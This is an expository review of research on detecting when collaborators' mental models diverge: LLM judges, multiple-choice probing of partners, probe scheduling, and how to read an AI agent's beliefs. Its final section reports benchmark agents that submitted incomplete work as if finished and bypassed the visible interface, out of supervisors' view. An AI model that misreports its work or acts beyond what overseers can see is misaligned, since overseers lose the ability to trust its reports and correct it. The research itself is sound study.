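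The judge was also unreliable. When the researchers checked its work on one dialogue, between 72.5 and 87.6 percent of the discrepancies it had found in the models' records were real, but only 52.4 percent of those in the students' records were. If these rates held for the other five dialogues, the students would have the fewest real discrepancies, about 830, compared with 1,000 to 2,500 for each model. This estimate is rough, and the check doesn't show how many discrepancies the judge missed. Each model also judged its own records, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged the students'.

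All three models are now old. Their mistakes clustered where people referred to locations or where the transcript reproduced stumbling speech. Newer models may handle both better, but they still couldn't see which room the searcher was in.

Fixed rules can also replace some of a model's guesswork. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), human annotators recorded whether each speaker accepted, doubted or denied each statement about a shared building task. A program then used these records to work out the common ground. It added a statement when at least two people accepted it, dropped anyone who doubted the statement from the group sharing it, and removed the statement if anyone denied it.

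Under one of its rules, "Saying is Believing", the program would record at 14:25 that the field engineer believes the breaker is closed. It would keep this out of the common ground until the controller accepted it, which would make a useful alarm. But the program would have no record of the controller's belief that the breaker is open unless she had said so.

### When the monitor knows more than the partners

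*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) found that giving a model more information, such as a map or an equipment log, can make it worse at noticing when partners don't understand each other.

For each of 13,077 expressions in 128 recorded conversations, a model had to decide whether both people had the same landmark in mind. In each conversation, one person guides another along a route, and their maps differ in places. In one case, the guide's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only one, so they can both talk about "the parked van" and mean different vans. The correct answers came from the annotation scheme in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025), which records what the speaker meant separately from what the listener understood, with help from language models.

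They did in 72.1 percent of cases. The remaining cases include real misunderstandings and expressions whose meaning the partners had not yet settled. The results for the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, work out as follows for every 1,000 expressions:

| | Cases | Right without maps | Right with both maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners meant the same thing | 721 | 425 | 593 |
| Partners did not (or not yet) | 279 | 189 | 145 |
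| All | 1,000 | 614 | 737 |

The maps raised the model's overall accuracy from 61 to 74 percent, but a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 72 percent. With the maps, the model also detected fewer cases of divergence. Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect as pictures, while blank pictures made the model more likely to answer "no". Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the partners had understood each other.

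The models in this study were small, and some showed the bias less than others, so a larger model might avoid it. It is still easy to build this mistake into a monitor, for example by assuming that both engineers have read that the breaker is closed because both can open the log that shows it.

### Why distance between texts is a poor signal

A simpler monitor would ignore beliefs and measure how much messages differ in meaning. It would use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They resemble the positions in latent semantic analysis, but a neural network produces them. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. One might expect this distance to grow as partners' mental models diverge.

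Arman (2026), in *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance*, tested the idea in a simulation. She added noise to the middle of some ordinary conversations, then measured the distance between each turn and a running summary of the conversation. The average distance was already between 0.6 and 0.8 in conversations without noise, because people ask follow-up questions and change the subject. The monitor flagged most turns with or without noise, and every flag in the clean conversations was a false alarm.

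She then measured each turn's distance from the first two turns of the conversation instead, which worked better. Clean turns averaged 0.70 and noisy turns 0.88. A randomly chosen noisy turn would be further away than a randomly chosen clean one about 83 percent of the time. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 0.85 would catch about 60 percent of the noisy turns and go off for about 18 percent of the clean ones. Arman concludes that the first version failed because of its reference point, and that embeddings can detect noise.

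However, the distance between messages can be low when partners' beliefs diverge and high when they don't. Two engineers who disagree about a breaker are still talking about the same thing, so their messages may be close together, as in latent semantic analysis. If the field engineer mentions lunch, the distance jumps although nobody's beliefs about the job have changed. The better reference point would also stop working on a long job, because by the third day of repairs the conversation will have moved far from its first two messages for good reasons.

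### Asking the partners

*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, Tsinghua University, August 2026) proposes a different use for language models. It studies conversations that end in apparent agreement while the participants still differ about goals, assumptions or plans. In the paper's example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old system written in Lua, but the engineer spends the week on its modern successor, PyTorch.

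Nothing in that conversation would alert a monitor, because neither person hesitates, objects or contradicts the other. Asking them whether they disagree about anything wouldn't help either, since both would sincerely say no. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model write questions, and leave it to the participants' answers to show whether they disagree:

1. The model, which they call a prober, reads the transcript and a short public description of each participant. It writes a few multiple-choice questions about matters on which the participants seem to agree.
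2. Each participant answers alone.
3. If two participants choose different options, the question has found a possible hidden disagreement.
4. A filter discards differences that come only from the wording, that the participants had already debated openly, or that repeat an earlier question.

Suppose the engineers agree to "finish the north line today". A prober might ask them whether the line counts as finished when the crew has repaired it, when it has passed its tests, or when customers have power again. If the field engineer answers that it's when the crew has repaired it, and the controller that it's when customers have power, the controller may promise the hospital electricity that the field engineer doesn't plan to deliver until tomorrow.

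Like a freeze probe, this method compares separate answers to the same question, but a program chooses the questions afterwards from what the partners said. It therefore needs far less preparation and suits conversations that nobody could have planned for.

### How the scoring works

To score a prober, researchers need to know which disagreements it should have found, and real transcripts don't come with a list of them. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, create pairs of coworkers with private goals and unstated assumptions, plant a few disagreements between them, and write a conversation in which neither person spelled out those disagreements. The test set has 300 conversations, in fields that include medicine, law and software engineering.

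Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, played each participant and answered the questions using that person's private assumptions and thoughts. GPT-5.4 applied the filter and sorted each question into one of three categories:

- A: the answers differ, the filter accepts the difference, and it matches a planted disagreement.
- B: the answers differ and the filter accepts the difference, but nobody planted it.
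- C: the answers are the same, or the filter rejects the difference.

*Precision* is the share of questions that succeeded, leaving out category B. *Recall* is the share of planted disagreements that the questions found. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

precision = A / (A + C)

recall = planted disagreements found / all planted disagreements

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

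In one test conversation, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, discuss software that looks for insider trading. They agree to "refresh the graph", but Nina means running the existing program again on recent data, and Leo means changing how the program builds the graph. The conversation contains four planted disagreements of this kind. A prober the researchers had trained for this task asked five questions. Four each found a different planted disagreement, and the fifth repeated an earlier one. The prober's precision was 4/5 = 0.80, its recall 4/4 = 1 and its F1 0.89.

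GPT-5.4 asked twelve questions about the same conversation and got an F1 of zero. Six questions drew matching answers. Three touched on planted disagreements that the filter had marked as already visible in the conversation. The other three found differences that nobody had planted, which put them in category B, where they received no credit. A low score can therefore mean that a prober found disagreements that weren't on the list.

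### What the scores show

The researchers compared two ways of using each model. In *direct prompting*, the model reads the transcript and lists the hidden disagreements itself. In *probing*, it writes questions for the participants. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct prompting | 29.6 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4, probing | 44.7 | 57.7 | 49.5 |
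| Trained prober | 50.5 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4, probing with private context | 85.3 | 83.9 | 84.4 |

All nine models tested both ways scored higher with probing, by 5.7 to 17.9 F1 points. A likely reason is that listing disagreements requires guessing what each person thinks, while writing questions only requires finding the right topic and offering options that separate the two views.

The trained prober began as Qwen3-8B, a small open model that scored 28.0 percent before training. After training, it scored higher than GPT-5.4, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

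The last row comes from a test in which the models also saw the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts. GPT-5.4's score rose from 49.5 to 84.4 percent. Untrained Qwen3-8B reached 76.4 percent, well above any model that had only the transcript and public descriptions. This suggests that the models lacked information more than reasoning ability. But the private material contained the assumptions behind the planted disagreements, which nearly gave the models the answers. The test doesn't show how much a monitor would gain from background it might realistically have, such as earlier emails.

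Looking for ambiguous words is not enough. When GPT-5.4 first picked the four most ambiguous expressions in a conversation and asked only about those, its F1 fell to 9.7 percent. Only about a quarter of the planted disagreements concerned the meaning of a term. In others, the participants differed on the standard for success, what a task included or which method to use. The engineers' disagreement about when the north line is finished concerns a standard, not the meaning of a technical term.

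There are several reasons for caution about these scores:

- The conversations were designed to hide the disagreements. Direct prompting was bound to struggle, and its low score can't show how often real disagreements leave no trace.
- The participants were simulated. They had their assumptions in writing and gave the same answer about 97 percent of the time when the researchers repeated a question. Real people forget things, change their minds and sometimes have no view until somebody asks.
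- GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, ran the filter and also took part in the test. A Gemini model and two doctoral students rated the conversations highly, which eases this concern but doesn't remove it.
- The researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so 49.5 percent is not the limit of what current models can do.

Liu and colleagues think better general reasoning is unlikely to solve the problem, because the models they tested all scored poorly and fairly close together. Those scores are weak evidence about later models, which might guess better from people's roles. Such a model could suspect, for example, that a client's old codebase uses the old Torch. But if nothing in the conversation or the participants' roles points to a disagreement, a model can only find it by luck.

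### Eighteen real meetings

The researchers also tested probing on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. The meetings lasted 9 to 90 minutes, and the participants already worked together, mostly on research in AI, medicine or software. After each meeting, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.4 and the trained prober each wrote a set of questions from the transcript. The participants individually answered all three sets without knowing which model had written each one. They then saw the questions they had answered differently and judged whether each showed a genuine hidden disagreement.

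The trained prober found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting. This figure counts a disagreement if at least one participant confirmed it. The researchers also report stricter counts:

| Who had to confirm it | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Trained prober |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Every participant | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

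Liu and colleagues prefer the loosest count because sometimes only the person with the unusual interpretation can recognise the disagreement. This is reasonable, but the loosest count also gives each question several chances to pass, and more chances in larger meetings. Across all 18 meetings, the trained prober found 52 hidden disagreements on the loosest count and 22 on the strictest. Even the strictest count averages more than one per meeting, among people who knew each other's work.

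The three models together found 87 distinct disagreements by the loosest count. The trained prober found 53 percent of these, and nobody knows how many all three missed. The study doesn't report whether any of the disagreements went on to cause problems, or whether participants would have given the same answers a day later. Some differences may reflect a hasty choice between two similar options, although participants had a chance to reject those.

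A larger gap in the evidence is that all three models in the meetings wrote questions, and none listed disagreements directly from the transcript. The comparison between asking and reading therefore comes only from the invented conversations. The real meetings show that questions reveal disagreements that participants say they had not resolved, but not how many of these a good reader of the transcript would have found.

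A further experiment tested whether bringing such disagreements into the open helps. AI agents made 65 group decisions in which each agent had some information the others lacked. Teams of Qwen3-8B agents chose correctly in only 16 cases after ordinary discussion, but in 23 when the trained prober questioned them and they discussed the answers on which they differed. When the agents had to look for hidden disagreements themselves, they held far more extra discussion but chose correctly in only 17 cases. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents improved from 43 to 48 with the trained prober. The prober's gains were only a few cases each, and they don't show that human teams would benefit in the same way.

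### What a monitor can miss

A program that looks for unacknowledged reports could have raised an alarm about the missed radio message at 14:26. But if the controller had misheard which breaker the message was about and answered "understood", the transcript would have shown a report and an acknowledgement. The engineer who agreed to learn Torch also gave no sign of his disagreement in the transcript. The meetings suggest that disagreements like his are common, so a monitor that only reads what partners write or say will probably miss many that could be found by asking a well-chosen question.

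Partners sometimes ask such questions themselves. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) report that 500 groups discussing a logic puzzle made an average of 3.46 probing remarks each, or about one message in ten. But people tend to probe when something seems wrong, and a hidden disagreement gives them no reason to.

A model can still read the transcript to help decide when to question the partners and what to ask. An unacknowledged report or a vague promise is a reason to ask both partners about it, even if it is poor evidence that they disagree. Their answers then provide the evidence, so the model's tendency to invent beliefs does less harm. An unnecessary question takes two people a few seconds to answer, whereas a false claim about what a colleague believes could start a needless argument.

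Probing can't find a mistake that both partners share, because their answers match and the scoring counts the question as a failure.

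## How can drift be tracked over hours, days or months?

If two engineers give different answers about a breaker at 14:30, a researcher knows that their beliefs differ at that moment. To find out whether they are drifting apart, the researcher has to ask again later and judge whether any change in the answers reflects a change in belief. Knowing how partners' mental models usually change over time helps. Most people would probably guess that working together makes those models more alike.

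### Do partners' pictures converge?

*Exploring the Content of Shared Mental Models in Project Teams* (McComb, 2005) followed 25 teams of business students through a semester-long project. The students completed questionnaires just after hearing about the project, a week later, at mid-semester and at the end. They finished sentences such as "The goals of our project are ...", and two raters scored how well teammates' answers agreed.

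Agreement about how the team would work, communicate and organise itself rose significantly in the first week. Agreement about goals did not, perhaps because the students had just heard a thorough explanation of them. Over the semester, the content of the answers changed while agreement stayed high. For example, teammates first described the overall goal and later described detailed tasks. Similarity scores can therefore stay flat while partners' mental models change a lot, if the models change in the same way.

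McComb also had teams of three draw up staff schedules in two sessions, three to seven days apart. Between sessions, teammates' agreement about whether the team had capable members rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on her index, and their agreement about cooperation rose from 0.75 to 0.83. These were opinions about the team, so the result doesn't show that teammates agreed more about the facts of the task.

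Levesque, Wilson and Wholey (2001), in *Cognitive divergence and shared mental models in software development project teams*, also expected convergence, but team members' mental models of the group's work and of each other's expertise did not become more similar over time. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which tests whether a set of correlations fits a proposed chain of causes. In the chain they report, members' roles became more distinct, so members interacted less, and their shared mental models declined. The correlations make this chain plausible but can't prove it, because members who misunderstood each other might also have talked less and divided up the work as a result.

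Van der Haar (2014), in *Getting on the same page*, observed 32 Dutch emergency command teams in realistic exercises. Officers from the fire service, the police and the medical service met briefly, returned to their own units, then met again. After each meeting, the researchers froze the exercise for about a minute while every officer ticked which processes, such as traffic control, the incident now required, from a list of at least 15. Between the first and second meetings, the similarity of officers' selections rose in 11 teams, fell in 17 and stayed the same in four.

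Those counts probably include a lot of noise. The researchers scored each process with a reversed version of Blau's index, a measure of variety:

similarity = p² + (1 − p)²

Here p is the proportion of officers who ticked the process. If all three officers agree, the similarity is 1. If two tick it and one doesn't, the similarity is 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.56. On a list of 15 processes, one such split lowers the team's average by about three percentage points. The researchers counted any change as a rise or a fall, so one officer's tick could move a team from "stable" to "decreasing".

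Teams whose similarity rose did better than the four stable teams, but not significantly better than teams whose similarity fell. Each one percent rise in similarity could add about 0.03 points to the quality of a team's actions, on a seven-point scale. The chapter's text gives this gain as 2.81 points, which is a mistake because the analysis records a one percent change as 0.01.

### What separates the cases

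The amount of contact between partners probably explains part of the difference. The theoretical paper *Mental Model Convergence* (2007) proposes that team members' mental models converge as they interact, gathering information and observing each other. McComb's students had to work out together how to run a new project. In Levesque and colleagues' teams, specialisation was associated with less interaction. The Dutch officers also spent time apart between meetings, and each learned different things from their own unit.

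The power engineers might go through both phases. On the first morning, they plan the repairs together and their mental models converge. By the third day, he is at the substation, she is dealing with the hospital, and they call each other only when something goes wrong. Some of the resulting difference is healthy specialisation, but they may also differ about things they both rely on.

Contact can't be the whole explanation. Van der Haar cites two laboratory studies of students in which team members' knowledge of the task did not change over time. She also reports that *Team cognition* (He, Butler and King, 2007) found that the growth of shared understanding depended on members' interactions, how well they knew each other at the start, and the team's gender mix. The studies also measured different things at different stages. Views on how to organise a project may settle within a week, while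 views on what an emergency requires can change within minutes. A study would have to vary contact and specialisation separately to show how much each matters.

Partners may also need to differ at some stages of a job. In *Aligning Differences*, Lix, Goldberg and colleagues studied 117 remote software teams whose projects lasted 159 days on average. They used over 800,000 Slack messages to estimate how far the meanings that teammates expressed differed. Members of successful teams differed more while generating ideas and less while coordinating their work. A rise in measured divergence during a planning week might therefore be a good sign.

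This method suits long projects, but it can't show precisely when a divergence occurred. A typical five-person team sent about 1,900 messages in public channels over its whole project, or 12 a day. That may be enough to compare successive two-week phases, but not successive hours.

Other researchers ask people how similar they think their mental models are. *Tracking individual trajectories of perceived shared mental models* (Santos, Li and de Jong, 2023) surveyed more than 300 people six times during their first 12 weeks in a new project team. In initial analyses, some people's ratings stayed high or low throughout, while others rose, fell, or rose and then fell. *Sharing time and goals in dyads* (Van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong, 2023) found that perceived similarity helped explain the link between how long pairs had worked together and how well they performed. But these ratings can't detect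 drift that nobody has noticed.

### Labelling every action in a half-hour task

*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records perceived agreement in more detail. Twenty-five pairs did a map-drawing task by text chat. A guide had a map with a route on it, and a follower had to draw the same route on a map that showed only the landmarks. The guide could watch the drawing live in 13 of the pairs. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average.

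The researchers collected the participants' views in two stages:

1. When the pair had drawn 25, 50 and 75 percent of the route, the program asked participants to say aloud what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and why they were acting as they were. This took 10 to 20 seconds.
2. Straight after the task, participants went back through their own actions one by one, with a screenshot of each. They explained each action aloud and answered four multiple-choice questions about that moment. Three covered the team's goal, the partner's intent and their own reasoning, and the fourth asked whether the pair had been "on the same page".

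This produced labels for 2,987 actions. Participants felt increasingly aligned as the task progressed, and more so when the guide could see the drawing. Yet the drawings were no more accurate in those pairs. On average, 65 percent of the squares the follower drew through were on the true route when the guide could watch, and 67 percent when the guide could not. Participants judged that their partner had misunderstood in fewer than 4 percent of their actions, although about a third of the drawn squares were off the route. Some of those squares may reflect clumsy drawing, but the gap is a reason not to treat perceived agreement as evidence of a correct shared understanding.

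Chen and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict a participant's next labels from the pair's earlier actions, the participant's earlier labels and a short personal profile. The table shows the range of accuracy across four general models and both versions of the task, alongside the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model they trained on this data.

| Label | General models, follower | General models, guide | Trained model, follower | Trained model, guide |
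|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team goal | 64–75% | 35–56% | 81–88% | 37–51% |
| Partner's intent | 67–76% | 34–58% | 84% | 40–47% |
| Own reasoning | 52–60% | 23–32% | 65–70% | 28–30% |

Followers were easier to predict, probably because they were responding to instructions that the model could read. The chat contained less evidence of what the guides were thinking about the route.

In the six sessions held out for testing, participants chose "understood and aligned" for the partner's intent about 65 percent of the time. A program that always gave that answer would come close to the general models' scores for followers and might well beat their scores for guides, but it would miss every misunderstanding. The published scores also don't include predictions of the "same page" answer, and high accuracy on the other labels doesn't show that a model can detect the rare moments when partners' understanding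 diverges.

People may also misremember what they thought. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared what participants said during the task with the explanations they gave afterwards for the same stretch of work. The average similarity in meaning was 0.43 when both came from the same person, and 0.33 when the explanations came from other participants at the same point in the task. They conclude that the later labels preserve something specific to each person.

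This only weakly supports the labels. While labelling each action, participants could see what they had said at the nearest checkpoint, so they may have repeated it. People also tend to reuse their own phrases, which would raise the score even if they remembered the moment poorly. Hindsight could be a bigger problem on a long job. If the controller has since learned that the breaker was closed, she may say she had doubts at 14:25 when she had none.

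### How long can a divergence go undetected?

Suppose a researcher questions the engineers every hour, and each probe covers a random quarter of the facts that both need to know. At some random moment they begin to disagree about one of those facts, and the disagreement lasts. The next probe is 30 minutes away on average. Each probe has a one-in-four chance of including the right question, so it takes four probes on average to find the disagreement. The delay is 30 minutes plus three further hours, or 210 minutes. In general:

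average delay = T × (1/q − 1/2)

T is the time between probes, and q is the proportion of the relevant facts that each probe covers. Here the delay is 60 × (4 − 0.5) = 210 minutes.

Individual delays vary widely around the average. The researcher would find half of such disagreements within about two and a half hours, but would still have missed one in ten after eight hours. The formula also applies only if partners who disagree always give different answers. If their answers match by chance one time in five, the effective value of q drops from 0.25 to 0.20 and the average delay rises to 270 minutes.

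Much of the delay comes from choosing the questions at random, because some facts come up twice before others come up once. A researcher can avoid this by dividing the facts into four sets and working through them in turn:

| Schedule | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every half-hour, a random eighth of the facts | 225 minutes | No limit |
| Every hour, a random quarter | 210 minutes | No limit |
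| Every hour, four sets in a new random order every four hours | 139 minutes | 7 hours |
| Every hour, four sets in a fixed order | 120 minutes | 4 hours |
| Every hour, all the facts | 30 minutes | 1 hour |

The first four schedules use the same number of questions per day, and the last uses four times as many. The fixed order is the fastest of the four, but partners may learn when each question is due, so a changing order is probably worth the extra 19 minutes. Every probe can include a few critical facts, such as the position of the breaker.

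Even then, an hourly probe may come too late. If the researcher first asks about the breaker at 15:00, the repair crew may already be at the line.

### Probing after events

Researchers can instead question the partners after an event that is likely to make their mental models diverge, such as a change of plan, a shift handover or someone's return from a break. If closing a breaker automatically triggers a question five minutes later, the researcher learns at 14:30 that the engineers disagree.

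The benefit of event probes depends on how many divergences begin with an event the researcher thought to include. Suppose 60 percent do, and event probes detect these after five minutes, while hourly random probes detect the other 40 percent after an average of 210 minutes. The average delay is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 210 = 87 minutes. A good schedule needs both kinds of probe, because event probes alone would miss that 40 percent.

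Whether a probe comes just before or just after an event also matters. Van der Haar's officers answered after each meeting, when they had just shared their news and their pictures of the situation should have been most alike, so their answers show what the meeting achieved. Questions just before the second meeting would have shown how far the officers had drifted while they were apart. Similarly, when the controller returns from a four-hour rest, a probe before she reads the log shows what she missed, and a probe after the handover shows whether she learned it from the handover.

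Event probes concentrate on moments when disagreement is most likely, so they overstate how often partners disagree over a whole day. Researchers should calculate that figure from the randomly timed probes alone. Also, if a question always follows a switching operation, the controller can infer from the question that somebody has switched something.

Chen and colleagues tied their checkpoints to progress through the task instead of the clock or particular events, so every pair answered at comparable stages, whatever its speed. But a pair that gets stuck, possibly because of a misunderstanding, reaches the next checkpoint late.

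### Telling drift from noise

Suppose the engineers disagree on four of 20 questions in the morning and six of 20 in the afternoon. This increase could occur without drift. If every question had a one-in-five chance of producing a disagreement all day, a rise of two or more would happen by luck more than a quarter of the time.

Repeating some of the same questions shows the researcher which answers changed. If the engineers still disagree on the original four and now also on two others, the researcher can ask what happened with those two. Repeated questions also show how consistently each person answers. Two people who hold the same belief will appear to disagree 18 percent of the time if each picks the wrong one of two options one time in ten. To estimate this error, the researcher can ask a question about something unchanged, then ask it again within a few minutes. The method should also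 stay the same. In *Evaluating shared mental model measures*, different methods barely agreed about the same pairs, so switching from relatedness ratings to concept maps halfway through a job could look like drift.

Each pair also needs its own baseline. The number of discrepancies differed up to fourfold between Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's pairs, so a count that is ordinary for one pair could be a sharp rise for another. One early measurement isn't enough, because a pair that scores unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed. This may have happened in Van der Haar's data, where teams that started with higher similarity tended to lose more of it (a correlation of −0.27, too weak to be sure of with 32 teams). Three or four probes during a settled period would give a steadier baseline and show how much the pair's score normally varies.

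New questions have to be as hard as the ones they replace. If the morning's questions are about breakers and the afternoon's are about load forecasts, disagreement may rise only because forecasts are harder. With many pairs, the researcher can give half the pairs set A first and the other half set B first, so that any difference in difficulty cancels out on average. With a single pair, the researcher must instead try both sets beforehand on people who do similar work and drop the questions that turn out much easier or harder than the rest.

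### When probing closes the gap

Repeated probes, like a single freeze, may prompt partners to check with each other. If they do, later probes will measure less divergence than there would have been without the earlier ones.

The effect could account for some of the convergence in McComb's study. Her first questionnaire asked students how their team had discussed coordinating its work. This might well have prompted teams that had not discussed it yet to do so that week, and their members would then have agreed more on the second questionnaire. All 25 teams took part from the start, so the results can't show how much they would have converged without being asked about their coordination.

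To estimate how much the questions themselves reduce disagreement, the researcher can randomly divide the relevant facts into two halves, ask about one half every hour and leave the other until the end of the day. Suppose the engineers then disagree on 10 percent of the facts they were asked about hourly and 25 percent of the others. The 15-point gap estimates how much the questions helped, and 25 percent is the better estimate of ordinary drift. It may still be too low, because engineers who call each other about the breaker can easily go on to discuss the facts that were held back. The researcher could log who called whom after each round of questions to see how often this happens.

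This effect is useful to someone who mainly wants to prevent accidents, because a question that makes the controller pick up the radio can help close a gap between the partners' mental models. In that case, the researcher should report how many gaps partners closed after a probe and how many remained.

### Short sessions and long jobs

Most close measurements come from sessions much shorter than the work they are meant to represent. The map task lasted 28 minutes on average, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's pairs played for 32 minutes, and the drone crews flew for at most 200 minutes in all. If hourly probes each covered a random quarter of the facts, detecting a divergence would take longer, on average, than any of these sessions lasted.

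The longer studies measured less often or less directly:

| Study | Time covered | What researchers collected |
|---|---|---|
| Saner and colleagues | 3 days | Answers about the situation at 15 stops |
| Santos and colleagues | 12 weeks | Six ratings of perceived similarity |
| McComb | One semester | Four questionnaires about teamwork |
| Lix and colleagues | 159 days on average | Chat messages |

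None of these studies followed the same partners for months while repeatedly checking what each believed about the state of the job. Short sessions, such as a 28-minute task, leave out much of what might cause drift in real work, including overnight breaks, handovers between colleagues, forgotten decisions from the week before and specialization. The convergence in the map task may therefore be closer to what happened on the engineers' first morning than on their third day.

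A researcher could probe closely on one randomly chosen day every two weeks, because hourly questions for five months would be too burdensome. This comes to 11 or 12 days over a 159-day project. The researcher could also add a short probe after each major change of plan. Messages and work logs from the days in between could then help to date any divergence that the answers reveal.

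## What should stand for an AI agent's picture of the task?

When a researcher asks an engineer whether a breaker is open, the engineer gives one answer, which the researcher can reasonably treat as the engineer's belief. If an AI agent takes over the engineer's job, the researcher can look for its "belief" in several places and may find contradictory answers.

Most current AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a job by choosing an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. Suppose the power company gives such an agent the field engineer's switching work. At 14:10 the agent reads a sensor and finds the breaker open. At 14:25 the hospital asks for power, so the agent sends a command that closes the breaker. At 14:30 a researcher looking for the agent's picture of the breaker might find all of this:

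| Source | What it contains at 14:30 |
|---|---|
| Environment | The breaker is closed |
| Action log | Command to close the breaker, sent at 14:25 and accepted |
| Written plan, from 13:50 | Keep the breaker open until the crew has finished |
| Context window | The 14:10 reading, "open"; the software has deleted the 14:25 command to save space |
| Stored memory, from yesterday | Breaker out of service |
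| The agent's answer when asked | "The breaker is open" |

The *context window* holds the text and images the model can use to produce its next output. *Stored memory* is text that the agent saves elsewhere and can load later. The context window, stored memory, the log and the plan make up the agent record.

A freeze probe hides the displays to test what a person remembers, but an agent's context window serves as both display and memory. Deleting a sensor reading from the window removes information the agent would have used in the task, while leaving it there lets the agent copy the answer.

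*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that researchers measure their own model of a person's mental model, which never quite matches the one the person has. The form of the measured model depends on the method. With an AI agent, researchers also have to decide which part of the program to examine.

### The environment and the action log

The environment provides ground truth, such as whether a breaker is closed, but it doesn't show whether the agent has taken that into account. Every other source still needs checking against the environment, which is often practical for work on a computer.

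XLANG Lab and its collaborators did such checks in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on 108 long computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim across several websites. The median job would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers scored the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per job. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the jobs but earned 54.8 percent of the available partial credit. Many jobs therefore ended only partly done, and a person can easily mistake these for finished work.

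An action log shows which commands the agent issued and when. If ordinary software writes the log, the language model can't introduce errors or embellishments. But a log of commands doesn't show all their consequences. In one job, an agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site, as instructed, and unknowingly published a secret access key in one of the files. The log would show a successful upload. A command log also omits changes that other people make, such as a crew member closing a breaker by hand.

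Logs are also long. The best agent averaged 482 commands or other tool calls per job, so a supervisor is unlikely to read them all. A supervisor who watched only the screen would miss some of the work. In about a third of the tasks that the researchers examined for this, agents bypassed the visible interface, for example by pulling data directly from inside an application.

### Plans, context and memory

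A written plan is useful evidence of what an agent will do next, if the agent follows it. It is poor evidence of the current state of the job, because the agent may not update it. One job in *OSWORLD 2.0* required agents to process purchase orders while new messages arrived. One message overrode an earlier rule, and a later one changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often failed to fix an early decision once it was part of their working plan, despite later evidence.

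The context window is closer to what the model is using at a given moment, but the model may not use everything in it. The researchers found that agents sometimes noticed a problem and then submitted the work without correcting it. Finding a message in the context window therefore doesn't show that the agent will act on it.

The contents can also be out of date by the time the agent acts. In a travel-booking job, an advertisement kept moving around the screen. The agent took a screenshot, located the advertisement's close button, and clicked there, but the button had moved since the screenshot.

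The researchers also report that in long jobs, agents often kept the state of the job only in their context or in compressed versions of their earlier reasoning, and that facts gathered early could disappear before the final product was ready. In the expense-claim job, Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence through a long series of steps, but by the time it submitted the claim, it had got details of the daily allowances and attachments wrong. An agent's picture of a job can therefore drift even when no partner is involved.

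Completion rates fell as jobs got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of jobs that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a job that would take a person more than 163 minutes. Agents spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

This doesn't show how much of the failure came from lost information, because longer jobs also have more parts to get right. The account of how agents fail comes from reading records of their runs, and it doesn't give a rate for each kind of failure. Newer models may also keep track better. But the examples are enough to rule out treating the agent's record as ground truth. If the breaker is closed and the controller says so, but the agent's notes list it as open, a researcher who trusted the notes would mark her correct answer wrong.

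Facts saved in stored memory would survive deletion from the context window, but they could still go out of date. A note such as "Breaker out of service" may have been correct yesterday, but the agent can't tell how old it is unless it has a date. A researcher who uses stored memory should check when the agent wrote each entry and whether the agent has loaded it during the current job.

### Asking the agent

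The easiest way to compare an agent with a person is to ask both the same question. Unlike with a person, a researcher can copy the agent's current state, if the software allows it, then question the copy and discard it, so the question doesn't remind the working agent to check the breaker. Asking ten copies the same question can also reveal uncertainty that a single answer would not show, for example if six answer "open" and four answer "closed".

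However, the model generates its answer as new text from whatever is in its context window. In the example, the agent answers "open" because the software has deleted the command to close the breaker. Ten copies of that agent might all give the same wrong answer, so consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate.

Most evidence on how reliably agents report on their own work is indirect. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents submitted expense claims with wrong or missing details. Submitting a claim implies that it is ready, so these agents in effect reported unfinished work as finished. But *OSWORLD 2.0* tested whether agents could do the jobs, not whether they could answer questions about them. A direct test would stop agents at random points, ask what they had done and what remained, and check each statement against the environment.

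Until such tests exist, the best source depends on what the researcher wants to know. The best evidence of what the agent will do next is its plan and context window, and the best evidence of what it has done is the log, checked against the environment. To find out why the controller holds a mistaken belief, the researcher should look at what the agent told the controller, even if the agent's internal notes were correct.

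### Robots that store their beliefs

Some designs reduce the guesswork by having a machine store its beliefs as separate statements. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, tested this approach in 2020 with two simulated robots. They used an earlier framework from the same research group, which gives machines a formal way to represent six kinds of information:

- facts about the task, such as which objects and places exist
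- what each team member can do
- what each member knows, believes and is trying to achieve
- who has authority over whom, and what each member is obliged to do
- which activities are possible, and what has to be true before each can start
- who has which role

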